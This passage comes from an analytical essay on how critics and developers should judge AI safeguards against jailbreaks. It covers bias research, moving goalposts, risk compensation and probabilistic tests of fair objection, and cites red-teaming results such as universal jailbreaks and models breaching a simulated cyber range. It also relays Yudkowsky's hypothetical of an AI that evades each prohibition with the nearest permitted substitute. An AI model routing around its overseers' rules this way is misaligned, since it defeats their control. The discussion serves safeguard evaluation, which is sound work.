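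But the sceptic in this example should also become more confident in the safeguard. Her estimate that it meets the bar rises from 10% to about 39%, while the other reader's rises from 90% to 98%. Someone who rates a study as poor can still learn from it, which is close to what Guess and Coppock saw. Prior beliefs can justify moving less, but in a case like this they can't justify ignoring the evidence or moving against it. Lord and colleagues accepted in 1979 that people should read new evidence in the light of what they know. They thought the students' mistake was to discount a study because of their beliefs and then treat the remaining evidence as new support for those beliefs.

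Many critics of AI safeguards have good reason to be sceptical. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so someone who hears that a new system has none should ask how thoroughly it was tested. A developer that has investigated hundreds of announced jailbreaks and found most of them harmless also has good reason to doubt the next announcement. The important question is whether good evidence would change either side's estimate of how well the safeguards work, and by how much.

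### Choosing criteria to suit a favourite

Prior beliefs are a much weaker excuse when people change the criteria themselves. *Constructed Criteria* (2005), by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, reports three experiments on hiring. In one, participants considered applicants for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise but lacked formal education, and others were educated but lacked street experience. The researchers varied whether a man or a woman had each set of qualities.

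Participants changed their view of what the job needed, rather than seeing the men as having more of either quality than the women. They considered education more important when the male applicant had it than when he lacked it. When the job was professor of women's studies, the bias reversed, and participants favoured the qualifications the woman had.

A participant who believed that men make better police chiefs would have a reason, though a bad one, to prefer the man, but no reason to think that education matters more when a man has it. The qualities of a successful police chief might be a clue to what the job requires, but the qualities of a stranger whom participants knew only from a short description would hardly be one.

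In the last experiment, participants committed to the hiring criteria before they learned the applicants' sex, and the discrimination disappeared. This is the best experimental support for writing an acceptance criterion before testing. It also shows why such a criterion helps honest people. The participants who discriminated probably thought they were hiring on merit, and in a sense they were, but they had changed what they counted as merit.

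It is easy to make the same adjustment with safeguards because people can measure them in so many ways. One system might take experts a long time to break but block many harmless requests. Narrow jailbreaks might quickly break another, but it might catch most of the users who exploit them. People can sincerely decide that the most important measures are the ones that support what they already want, whether that is to release a system or to stop it.

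In the dispute over Fable 5, each side gave most weight to the consideration that favoured it. Anthropic emphasised how little the jailbreak revealed, and the officials emphasised how dangerous the model was without its safeguards. That alone is weak evidence of bias, because neither side invented its criterion for this dispute. Anthropic had been writing about universal jailbreaks since 2025, and the officials were partly repeating Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos. But nobody had set the weights in advance, so both sides could choose them after learning what Amazon's researchers had found.

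Hiring a police chief in a psychology experiment differs greatly from releasing a model. Participants had no financial stake in the choice and nobody to contradict them. A company has far more reason to favour its own product, but it also has lawyers, outside testers and competitors who may notice if its criteria change. We cannot tell from the experiments whether the incentive or the scrutiny matters more.

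### Widening a category as clear cases become rare

The research described so far concerns people who prefer one answer, but standards can also shift among people who have no preference. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people widen a category when clear examples of it become rare.

In the first experiment, students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share then stayed the same for some students but fell in steps to 6% for the others, who by the end were calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

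The effect persisted when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop was sudden. In another version, they asked participants to judge the same dot the same way each time. This instruction alone did not reduce the shift, but adding an offer of $10 to the five most consistent participants seems to have reduced it without eliminating it. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, the effect reversed and participants became less willing to call a dot blue.

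The last two experiments used judgments closer to the ones people make about safety. In one, participants decided whether computer-generated faces belonged to threatening people, and as threatening faces became rare, they began to see threats in milder ones. In the other, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for scientific studies. At first a third of the proposals were clearly unethical, but by the end only about 4% were. An ambiguous proposal might give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching. Students who saw the unethical proposals become rarer rejected more of the ambiguous ones than they had at the start.

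Suppose a panel of experts sorts jailbreak reports into serious and minor. In the first year, half the reports involve detailed help with weapons, and three years later only one in 20 does. If the panel behaves like the students, it will start to call some reports serious that it would once have called minor. Its yearly count of serious jailbreaks could then stay flat while the safeguards improve a great deal. Levari and colleagues warn that people working to reduce problems in other fields may likewise fail to see that they have succeeded.

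The effect would add to a trend that has nothing to do with psychology. As the first section explained, stricter classifiers can bring more reports of minor jailbreaks, so mild failures may draw attention because they make up most of the remaining failures. Models have also become more capable, so a failure that was mild in 2023 may be serious now. It would be hard to distinguish any widening of the category from these changes without rating old reports again.

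Developers' standards could drift in both directions. Staff who read jailbreak reports all day are in the position of the students who saw more and more blue dots, and they may gradually stop counting mild failures as failures. They and their customers may also become stricter about false positives. Once a company has replaced a prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic, a single refused debugging question can seem outrageous.

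Attempts to repeat or extend this work have had mixed results. In March 2026, Lukas Roeseler reported on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a web page nominating the study for replication, that he had reproduced the first experiment's results. He added that a student he supervised had failed to replicate the experiment with online participants, and that he was looking for partners to try again. Clearer Thinking, a project that repeats psychology studies, tested a related finding that women who see more thin bodies become more likely to call other bodies overweight. It found no significant effect among 201 women, whereas the original study found a strong effect among 419 people. It attributed its result to the design, which included too few bodies in the range where opinions were likely to change.

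Feedback seems to strongly affect how readily people report what they are looking for. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study, volunteers looked at pictures of skin lesions for signs of disease. When they were told after each picture whether they had been right, they became less likely to report disease when it was rare. Without feedback, that effect disappeared, and there was at most a weak tendency the other way. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a review of similar research, describes a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer.

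Feedback could push critics and developers in opposite directions. The public mostly hears about a safeguard when it fails, because blocked attacks rarely make the news. This feedback resembles that in the mammography experiment and might make outsiders too quick to see serious failures. A company's reviewers, who learn that most of their alarms were false, might become too slow to see them. Nobody in these experiments judged jailbreaks, so this is a guess, but a company could test it on its own staff.

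Psychologists also disagree about why the effect occurs. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss the idea that people judge each case by its place among those they have seen recently, so a middling case looks more extreme once the extreme ones are gone. As support, they cite a later study by Levari in which the effect shrank or vanished when he stretched the range of the rare category so that middling cases kept their relative place. But the effect appears in judgments of women's bodies and not men's, which suggests that cultural expectations play a part. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a similar task, and it leaned towards the common category instead of the rare one. If relative position is the main cause, showing people a few old and severe jailbreaks alongside the new ones might help keep their standards from shifting.

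People sometimes need a category to shift. Gilbert gives the example of a doctor in an emergency room (Medical Xpress, 2018). If the room is full of gunshot victims, a patient with a broken arm has to wait, but on a quiet day the doctor should treat the arm at once. Levari and colleagues contrast such cases with that of a radiologist, who should not start finding tumours in healthy tissue because she has seen few real ones lately. A security team deciding which jailbreak to fix next is in the doctor's position and should move to milder ones as the severe ones run out. An official deciding whether a jailbreak justifies taking a model off the market is closer to the radiologist. The team and the official can easily misunderstand each other if both use the word "serious".

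### Moving the goalposts

All of these tendencies can lead people to move the goalposts, which means making a harder demand after an opponent has met an earlier one, as if the first had never been made or had never been the real issue. The critic in the invented conversation would have done this if he had said a second filter would satisfy him and then asked about stolen passwords as though nothing had changed.

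The new demand may still be a good one. Stolen passwords are a real problem, and the developer should have an answer whether or not the critic has been consistent. His mistake is failing to acknowledge what she has achieved or explain why his earlier demand was too low. If critics never give credit for meeting a demand, a developer has little reason to try to meet the next one, and onlookers cannot tell whether the safeguards are getting better.

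Defenders of a safeguard usually move the goalposts by narrowing their claim. Suppose a company says its filter stops people from getting help with a certain weapon. After somebody gets help, the company says the filter stops people from getting it reliably. After somebody gets it reliably, the company says the filter stops people from getting it at scale. The last claim may be true, and it may be the only one that ever mattered. Scientists often narrow their claims in response to evidence. The company is moving the goalposts only if it insists that the filter has worked as promised all along.

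People who ask for more are not necessarily dishonest. Levari's students could not keep their idea of blue constant even when he paid them to try, and the participants in the hiring experiments seem to have believed in the criteria they had just adjusted. An accusation of bad faith will therefore often be false, and the people accused will reasonably resent it because they don't remember changing their minds. Asking what they would have accepted a month ago is more useful, though without a written record they may not be able to say.

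### The nirvana fallacy

Some demands never change because they were impossible to meet from the start. The economist Harold Demsetz described the error behind many of them in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), a reply to Kenneth Arrow's argument that free markets invest too little in invention. Demsetz complained that Arrow had compared real markets with an ideal and, when they fell short, concluded that the government should step in, without showing that a real government would do better. Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach" (others have since called it the nirvana fallacy) and wanted economists to compare real arrangements with each other.

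Applied to safeguards, the fallacy is to argue that a classifier is no good because it can be beaten. That conclusion follows only if some available alternative is better. In the first section's example, a classifier let through 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, which may be too many. But without the classifier all 1,000 would get through, and the stricter setting would block tens of thousands more harmless requests. Withdrawing the model would stop all 1,000 but leave every harmless request unanswered, and some of the people behind the harmful ones would take them to another model. A critic who thinks 100 is too many has to prefer one of these options or propose another that somebody could build.

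Motivated scepticism makes the fallacy tempting. Anybody who examines a real safeguard's test results for long enough will find a weakness, but an imaginary perfect safeguard has no results to examine.

A demand for perfection doesn't always involve the fallacy. Gary Marcus was comparing two real options, curtailing language models and living with jailbreaks. Someone who argues against releasing a model at all makes a mistake only if she assumes that withholding it has no drawbacks. Demsetz named that mistake too, calling it the fallacy of the free lunch. Withholding Fable 5 had drawbacks, and Moussouris and other security specialists argued that defenders bore them.

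Developers commit the same fallacy when they write about regulation. A company may object that a licensing rule would be slow, that officials would make mistakes and that the rule would not cover foreign models. All of that may be true of even the best possible rule, and that rule might still be better than none.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake and compare a safeguard with an alternative that almost anything would beat. A classifier that stopped a third of the attacks that get past refusal training would be clearly better than no classifier, but it would still be a bad one, given that Anthropic's classifier stopped nearly all of them in an early test. Demsetz's method therefore requires comparing a safeguard with the best realistic alternative, and the developer usually knows more than its critics about what that is.

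## Why a new objection can be fair

A critic who keeps finding fault may be right every time, though they may also be checking unwelcome evidence too hard. Safeguards can fail in many ways, the models behind them change, and fixing one problem can make another worse, so even a fair-minded critic with a fixed standard would probably raise a series of objections.

### One counterexample is enough

"No attack gets past this filter" is a universal claim, covering every attack that anybody could try. One successful attack disproves it, and no number of failed attacks can prove it. Suppose a developer makes the claim and a critic shows her an attack that works. She repairs the filter and makes the claim again, and he comes back with another attack. He has held her to the same standard both times, but her second claim is a new one, about the repaired filter, and nobody had tested it. The repair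 probably improved the filter, but she claimed that it stops every attack, not that it had improved.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) points out that a break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because it may have a flaw that nobody has found yet. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security to science. The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientific theories improve when people try to refute them, and Imre Lakatos said much the same of mathematical theorems. On this view, a critic with a working attack has helped the developer, who should now make a claim that survives it.

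Lakatos also described a worse response, in which defenders of a formula about polyhedra, when shown a solid that did not fit it, declared that the solid was not really a polyhedron. A company does something similar if it answers each new attack by saying that the attack was not a true jailbreak. That answer is easier to defend if the company published its definition beforehand, as Anthropic did with its definition of a universal jailbreak.

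Defences that passed their makers' tests have often failed against testers who adapted to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, likewise notes that filters and monitors are imperfect, especially against attacks designed to defeat them. So a critic may have good reason to ask for a new kind of test after a safeguard has passed the old kind.

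Herley's asymmetry also works against critics. One break-in refutes the claim that a set of safeguards is sufficient, but nothing can refute the claim that a further safeguard is necessary, because nobody can know that a system without it is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but this does not refute the advice that such passwords are unsafe, since a thief may guess his tomorrow. New evidence can therefore add to the list of necessary measures but never shorten it, and the list may become impossible to follow. Someone with 100 accounts who obeyed the advice to use a different, moderately strong password for each would have to remember as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

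Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. The critic in the nerve-agent conversation might predict that testers given one laboratory's password will have usable instructions within a day unless the company also requires a second form of identification. The company can test this, and if the testers fail, he should drop the demand or explain what the test missed. If he says only that a sufficiently motivated thief would get in, no test can count against his claim, because he can always say the testers were not motivated enough.

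A developer who defends a wide safety margin as necessary has the same problem. If nothing bad happens, the margin may have prevented a disaster or made no difference.

### Closing one route leaves the next

After a developer blocks an attack, the next successful one often closely resembles it. Eliezer Yudkowsky named a version of this problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital. His example concerns an AI's own behaviour rather than its users'. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. When the programmers add a penalty for heroin, it switches to cocaine. When they forbid a list of drugs, it considers inventing a new one. When they forbid it to administer any drug, it eventually considers paying humans to do so. Each time, the AI settles on an option very similar to the one just ruled out, because whatever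 made the old option attractive also makes the similar one attractive.

Yudkowsky gives three conditions for this to happen. First, something must be searching for a way to reach a goal. Second, there must be too many options for anybody to list all the close substitutes for a forbidden one. A programmer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can check every other square for a close substitute, but nobody can check every possible drug. Third, the people making the rules must lack an exact definition of what they want. A chess program does not need endless corrections about which positions count as wins, because the rules of chess define a win exactly.

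People who attack safeguards seem to meet all three conditions. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon is searching for a way to get them, he can word his request in more ways than anyone could list, and no developer has an exact definition of a harmful request. Yudkowsky himself mentions that when a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a very similar one that barely complies.

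Arbital's companion page *Patch resistance* discusses problems that tend to reappear elsewhere after a simple fix. It warns that a fix that worked at one level of capability will probably fail at a much higher one, but it adds that a patch-resistant problem may still have a solution. For example, early AI researchers tried to write logical rules to express that a ringing alarm suggests a burglar unless there has been an earthquake, and every attempt led to more special cases. This happened because logical rules were the wrong tool. Later researchers handled the whole problem compactly with causal models, which represent how likely each cause is to produce each effect.

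Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, made a related objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's page. He thought that an AI built to maximise something by any method not on a forbidden list was so plainly doomed that reasonable people would mostly not try to build it. He saw Yudkowsky's argument as a reason to reject that kind of design. For safeguards, the argument is strong against blocking one wording at a time, weaker against a classifier that learns a whole category of requests, and weaker still against Anthropic's blocking of almost all biology questions at Fable 5's launch. Blocking a whole subject leaves few close substitutes, but it also blocks many harmless requests.

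Developers can also reply that even if there is always another route, a patch can make it harder to find. How much harder depends on how many routes the patch closes. Suppose one in 100 of the attacks an expert thinks of will succeed, so he needs about 100 attempts on average. If each patch closes half of the remaining routes, he needs about 200 attempts after one patch and more than 100,000 after ten. But if each patch closes only the route he has just used, and thousands remain, his next search will take almost exactly as long as the last.

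The evidence suggests that some patches make systems considerably harder to break. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which developers need examples of specific failures to train against, while attackers keep finding new ones. They also report that attacks succeed less often than before, though the success rate is still fairly high. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists the rapid repair of universal jailbreaks among the reasons that certain systems have become much harder to break. A developer who relies on this reply should say how much harder her system has become to break, because otherwise the critic can fairly respond with another example.

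### When a safeguard is the reason for a release

A critic may accept a classifier on one model and reject a better classifier on the next without changing their standard. If the new classifier halves the chance of a serious failure, but the new model would make such a failure ten times as harmful, the expected harm is five times as high, and a critic who cares about expected harm should ask for stronger safeguards.

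Safeguards may encourage developers to release more dangerous models. Road safety researchers call this kind of response risk compensation, and *Alignment Backfire* (2026) summarises two early accounts of it. Sam Peltzman found in 1975 that laws requiring seat belts were associated with more aggressive driving, which cancelled part of the belts' benefit. Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982 that people have a target level of risk and, when something makes them safer, take more chances until they are back at it. If Wilde was right, seat belts may hardly help at all. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the comparison with AI, warning that a more reliable component doesn't make the whole system safe, partly because the people operating the system may respond by taking more risks.

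AI companies compensate openly, whereas drivers may do so without realising it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic would presumably not have sold Fable 5 to the public without its classifiers.

This affects how much credit a safeguard deserves. The classifier in the first section's example stopped 900 of 1,000 harmful requests. If the company would have released the model anyway, the classifier prevented 900 harmful answers. But if the company would otherwise have withheld the model, nobody would have sent it those 1,000 requests, and releasing it with the classifier led to 100 harmful answers. The company can weigh those 100 against the model's benefits and the fact that some of the same people would have found help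 elsewhere, but it can't also count the 900 blocked requests as harm prevented.

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) take this worry to an extreme in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling. With it, she will fall from a greater height, so a kind onlooker should refuse. They then replace the climber with an AI system and height with power. If the system is bound to fail, failure is worse when the system is more powerful, and safeguards delay the first failure until the system is more powerful, then the safeguards do more harm than good.

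They present this as a puzzle and consider several possible solutions. Safety might improve faster than danger grows, some measures might limit the damage from a failure, or the benefits and lessons might be worth the risk. They doubt all of these. Safeguards depend on fallible people and institutions, and each improvement is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision.

Cappelen and colleagues' argument is weaker against the safeguards discussed here than it first appears. An AI system will almost certainly be jailbroken, but they define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and nobody can be sure that one will happen. Jailbreaks are frequent and most do little harm, so developers have many small mistakes to learn from. Cappelen and colleagues also accept that aircraft checklists may have contributed to larger planes and therefore deadlier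 crashes, but they don't oppose the checklists, because they think air travel's benefits justify the risk. A developer can defend a release in the same way if she admits that the safeguard has raised the stakes and argues that the benefits justify it.

The extra risk doesn't have to cancel the benefit. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use. In the model, weak rules can backfire, but stronger rules in the right place can improve both safety and performance. The players are idealised, so this shows only that such an outcome is possible.

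### Answers that expire

The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The Institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

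According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the Institute listed several limits to this result. The models ran without their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

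Suppose a developer told a critic in the summer that a jailbreak of her model would matter little, because even without safeguards the model could not break into a well-defended network by itself. If her model was about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the Institute's test would have supported her. If her company then released a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, the critic could fairly raise the objection again, because the developer's answer was about the previous model.

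An objection that was right can also become wrong within months. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's safeguards. The AI Security Institute reports on its website that recent open-weight models match the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. As the available tools improve, a jailbreak of a particular closed model adds less to what an attacker can already do, and anybody rating its severity has to take this into account.

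But a critic may also accept nine small increases in risk and reasonably object to the tenth. Bengio and colleagues warn that, with open-weight models, small increases in risk over what already exists can add up to a substantial one. Someone who compares each release only with the one before it could approve every release without ever considering whether the total increase is acceptable.

The Institute thinks safeguards on the best models buy time before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use this period, which it calls an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen other defences. If so, a developer should state how long its assurance is meant to hold. Herley also asks critics to give a date, because a prediction that somebody will eventually break in can never be proved wrong without a deadline.

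### Many critics who sound like one

Different people raise different objections, though developers often complain about what "the critics" want. Suppose four people criticise a company's chatbot. Each has had one requirement since January and never changes it.

| Critic | Requirement since January | When the company meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A filter that checks answers as well as requests | March |
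| Ben | Expert testers need at least 200 hours to get through | June |
| Chloe | The filters refuse at most one harmless request in 1,000 | September |
| Dev | Vetted laboratories need more than a password to log in | Not yet |

In January, reporters quote Ana. The company adds the second filter in March, which satisfies Ana, and she starts writing about something else. The reporters then call Ben, who tells them that testers got past the filters in 40 hours. By June the company has made its filters strict enough to hold for 220 hours, but they now refuse one harmless request in 100, so the reporters quote Chloe. A better classifier satisfies her in September, and the reporters quote Dev next.

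The number of dissatisfied critics has fallen from four to one, but the company doesn't notice because there is always one objection in the news and satisfied critics rarely contact reporters. To the company, its critics seem to have demanded a second filter, then a stricter one, then a more lenient one, and then better logins. They appear to contradict themselves and to be impossible to satisfy.

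Real critics differ in much the same way. In August 2026, IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* quoted several of the company's security specialists. Jeff Crume thought that AI companies would always be fighting "a losing battle" but that it was worth fighting, and he worried about developers who put in no safeguards at all. Sophie Cunningham thought that no set of standards could anticipate everything an attacker might try. Marcus and Katie Conrad had written in January 2024 that guardrails always risk being too restrictive or too permissive and that none had yet found the balance, and in June 2026 Marcus wrote that this was still true. Somebody who read all three that summer might remember one critic who thinks safeguards are worthwhile, inadequate, too strict and too lax, even though Marcus, at least, had held the same position for more than two years.

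The same confusion can make a government seem to change its standard. In the dispute over Fable 5, Sacks wanted Anthropic to patch one jailbreak, while other officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Each side may have been consistent. But a government issues one order that the company has to follow, so officials, unlike independent critics, have a duty to agree on what would satisfy them. A company also has to answer for its statements as a whole, even if its engineers and its press office mean different things by "jailbreak".

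### Vulnerable in principle, harder to break in practice

Some critics think that all of this misses the point because every model is vulnerable in principle. CNAS gives the usual reason. A model learns from a limited set of examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. Better examples make it more accurate, but no model generalizes perfectly to every new case, so it will always answer some harmful requests.

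There is also a mathematical argument, from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), about filters that read each prompt before the model does. Such a filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than the model, so the model can work out things that the filter can't. The paper proves that, for any source of varied harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no much faster filter can tell apart from the harmless ones. The proof assumes there are cryptographic puzzles that take a fixed amount of time to solve, however much computing power somebody uses.

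The theorem proves that such a model exists, but according to the paper, the one it constructs may behave in a contrived way. The theorem doesn't show that attackers can easily find harmful prompts of this kind for Claude or GPT. It covers only filters that read prompts without access to the model's internal workings, whereas developers also put classifiers on the model's answers and internal activity, as CNAS notes. The result is a good reason to doubt anyone who promises a perfect prompt filter, but it is weak evidence about how long a real system with several safeguards would withstand attacks.

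The evidence on that question is better than the in-principle argument might suggest. The AI Security Institute tested how well two leading systems, released six months apart, resisted requests for help with biological misuse. An expert got past the first in ten minutes with a jailbreak that was already public, but getting past the second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. CNAS reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's defences had withstood 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak, although testers found narrower ones.

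Even so, seven hours is one working day, and a well-funded group could easily spare an expert for that long. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer, so the improvement matters most against amateurs. The improvement may also be temporary. CNAS says a stronger method of attack appeared in February 2026, and in April the Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

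The in-principle argument is of little use to anyone using a practical bar, because it applies equally to a system that lasts ten minutes and one that lasts seven hours. Marcus's claim that no guardrail has found the right balance is more useful, because evidence can count for or against it. If Anthropic's figures are right, its next-generation classifiers are evidence against the claim, since they refused fewer harmless requests than their predecessor and let fewer attacks through. Fable 5's launch, with its wide margins in biology and cybersecurity, is evidence for it.

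Developers can also misuse the in-principle argument by treating a weak safeguard as an example of a universal problem. The Institute found that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money its developer spends on them, and that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anybody could find. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models under the same conditions. Two withstood the attacks, and the other two were broken for less than $300 each. The developers of those two can't fairly excuse the result by saying that no safeguard is perfect.

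## How to tell a fair new objection from a moved standard

Counting objections doesn't tell a developer whether a critic is fair, because a fair critic and one whom no answer will satisfy may both raise one objection after another. She will learn more by asking the critic how confident he is that the safeguards are adequate, and asking again each time she answers an objection.

### Confidence should rise with each answer

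Suppose the critic in the conversation about nerve agents begins by listing five possible problems: gaps in the first filter, gaps in the second, banned users who open new accounts, stolen laboratory passwords, and dishonest laboratory staff. He gives each a 20% chance of being bad enough to make the safeguards inadequate by itself. He also thinks the problems are independent, so learning about one would not change his estimates for the others.

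The safeguards are adequate only if none of the five problems is real. Each has a 20% chance of being real, so the chance that none is real is 0.8^5, or about 33%. For k problems that each have a chance p of being real, the formula is (1 − p)^k. When the developer shows that one problem is not real, four remain, and the critic's confidence that none is real rises to about 41%.

The developer accepts his list but thinks each problem is only 5% likely to be real. The table shows how confident each person should be as the developer settles the problems.

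| Problems still open | Critic (20% each) | Developer (5% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 4 | 41% | 81% |
| 3 | 51% | 86% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The critic can fairly raise all five problems in turn. If he wants to be 90% sure, he will still be dissatisfied after four good answers, and the developer may feel that she has made no progress. But his confidence should have risen from 33% to 80%, and the gap between his confidence and hers should have shrunk from 44 points to 15. If he says he is as doubtful as when they started, either he has a concern he hasn't mentioned or he has thought of new problems.

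Few answers settle a problem completely. If each answer cuts the chance of a problem from 20% to 5%, the critic will be 77% confident after five answers that no problem remains. To be 90% confident, he would need each chance to be about 2%, so he can think every answer was good and still want better ones.

The developer may also find that a problem is real, and then his confidence should fall to zero until she repairs it. Before she checks the first problem, he sees an 80% chance that his confidence will rise to 41% and a 20% chance that it will fall to zero. The weighted average is 33%, the same as his current confidence.

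Yudkowsky shows in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that this is a general rule. Someone's confidence before a test must equal the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. If a good life is evidence that a woman is a witch, a bad life has to be evidence that she isn't.

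Critics of safeguards move the standard when they take a successful attack as proof that the safeguards are weak but a failed attack as proof that the testers were weak. Developers do the same when they say that a reported jailbreak shows how well their bug bounty works, while a month without reports shows how well their safeguards work. If a month without reports counts as evidence for the safeguards, a reported jailbreak has to count against them, even if it also shows that the bounty works.

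People can also use the rule to check their own numbers. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that her safeguards meet their bar, and thinks there is a 95% chance that they will pass an outside test. If passing would raise her confidence to 94%, failing would have to lower it to 14%. If failing would lower it only to 85%, passing would raise it only to about 90.3%, and she might reconsider whether the test is worth paying for.

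Yudkowsky's rule applies to a fixed claim. A developer who repairs the problems she finds is changing the safeguards, so she and the critic can both reasonably expect to become more confident in them over time.

### Problems that nobody has listed

If the critic thinks of five new problems after the developer has settled the first five, his confidence drops back to 33%, and she will probably accuse him of moving the standard. But he may only have started out too confident. If he expected to think of more problems, he should have allowed for them from the start. With ten problems at 20% each, he would have started at 11%, and her five answers would have raised his confidence to 33%.

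Past findings give some idea of how often unforeseen problems will turn up. Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good devised the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind. It is the number of findings that are the only one of their kind, divided by the total number of findings. If six of a company's 40 jailbreak reports are the only one of their kind, the chance is about 6 in 40, or 15%.

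This works because, if the 40 reports arrived in random order, each is equally likely to have come last. The last report was of a new kind only if no other report is of the same kind, which is true of six of the 40. The chance that the last report was of a new kind is therefore 15%, and the chance for the next one should be about the same.

Suppose the company then receives 40 more reports. If only four of the 80 reports are now the only report of their kind, the estimate has fallen to 5%, and the developer has some reason to say that people have found most of the common kinds. If 12 are, the estimate is still 15%. New kinds are arriving about as often as before, which is evidence against a claim that the list of problems is nearly complete. A critic who then predicts another new kind has good grounds, even if he can't describe it.

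The estimate doesn't measure how bad the next finding will be. Many of the new kinds may be minor jailbreaks, so a company should also run the calculation on its serious findings alone. The estimate also doesn't give the chance that a serious unlisted problem exists, so the critic can't put 15% into his multiplication and has to judge that chance himself. If he puts it at 30%, his confidence starts at 23% instead of 33%, and settling all five listed problems raises it only to 70%. After that, he should become more confident only if new kinds of serious problem become rare.

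### What the two calculations assume

The critic's multiplication is valid only if the problems are independent. If all five had one cause, such as a badly trained classifier, either all of them would be real or none would. He would then start at 80%, and settling one problem would settle the rest. The problems are also not independent if solving one worsens another, as when a stricter filter blocks more harmless requests.

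He also assumes that any one of the problems is enough to make the safeguards inadequate, but developers use several layers to prevent that. If the safeguards could withstand any one of the five problems but not two at once, he should start at 74%. A developer may therefore gain more by showing that the other layers hold when one fails than by settling several problems separately.

The 20% is the shakiest part. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that most uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance rather than randomness, so probability isn't always the best tool. Suppose a six-sided die has a star on at least one side and possibly on as many as four. One in six is a reasonable level of confidence that a star will come up, but if the question is whether a star could come up, four in six is reasonable too. CSET recommends methods that keep the two figures separate.

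The critic can also give a range. If he can only say that each problem is between 5% and 40% likely, his confidence starts somewhere between 8% and 77%. That range is nearly useless as an estimate, but the test still works because both ends should rise as the developer settles problems.

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that reports behave like random draws from a population that doesn't change, but jailbreak reports often don't behave that way. If a company fixes each kind of jailbreak as soon as somebody reports it, almost every kind will appear exactly once, and the estimate will be close to 100% however few kinds are left. A bounty that pays only the first finder has much the same effect. Copies of a jailbreak posted online make the estimate too low, because they make a single discovery look common. A company can avoid most of these distortions by having testers work separately on an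 unchanged copy of its system and report everything they find.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. It is 100% if every new wording is a new kind and zero if all jailbreaks are one kind. People can widen a category without noticing, as the students judging blue dots did, so someone with no stake in the result should define the kinds before the reports come in.

### Whether the stated objection is the real one

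A critic's confidence may also stay flat because his stated objection never mattered much to him. In his 2008 essay *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky describes people who reject his ideas about superintelligence because, they say, he doesn't have a PhD. Others then advise him to get one so that people will listen, which he thinks is a bad reason to get a PhD. A later repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Is That Your True Rejection?*, summarises the essay as saying that people's stated reason for rejecting something may not be their actual reason. The obvious check is to ask whether they would change their minds if someone met the objection.

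But people can have several real reasons at once. Solving any one of the critic's five problems will not change his mind. Settling stolen passwords, for example, only takes him from 33% to 41%. If the developer asks about each problem separately, he will honestly say each time that solving it would not be enough, and she may wrongly conclude that none of them is his true objection. She would do better to ask how much an answer would move him and what else he would need. A person with several real reasons can usually list them, though he may have trouble putting some into words.

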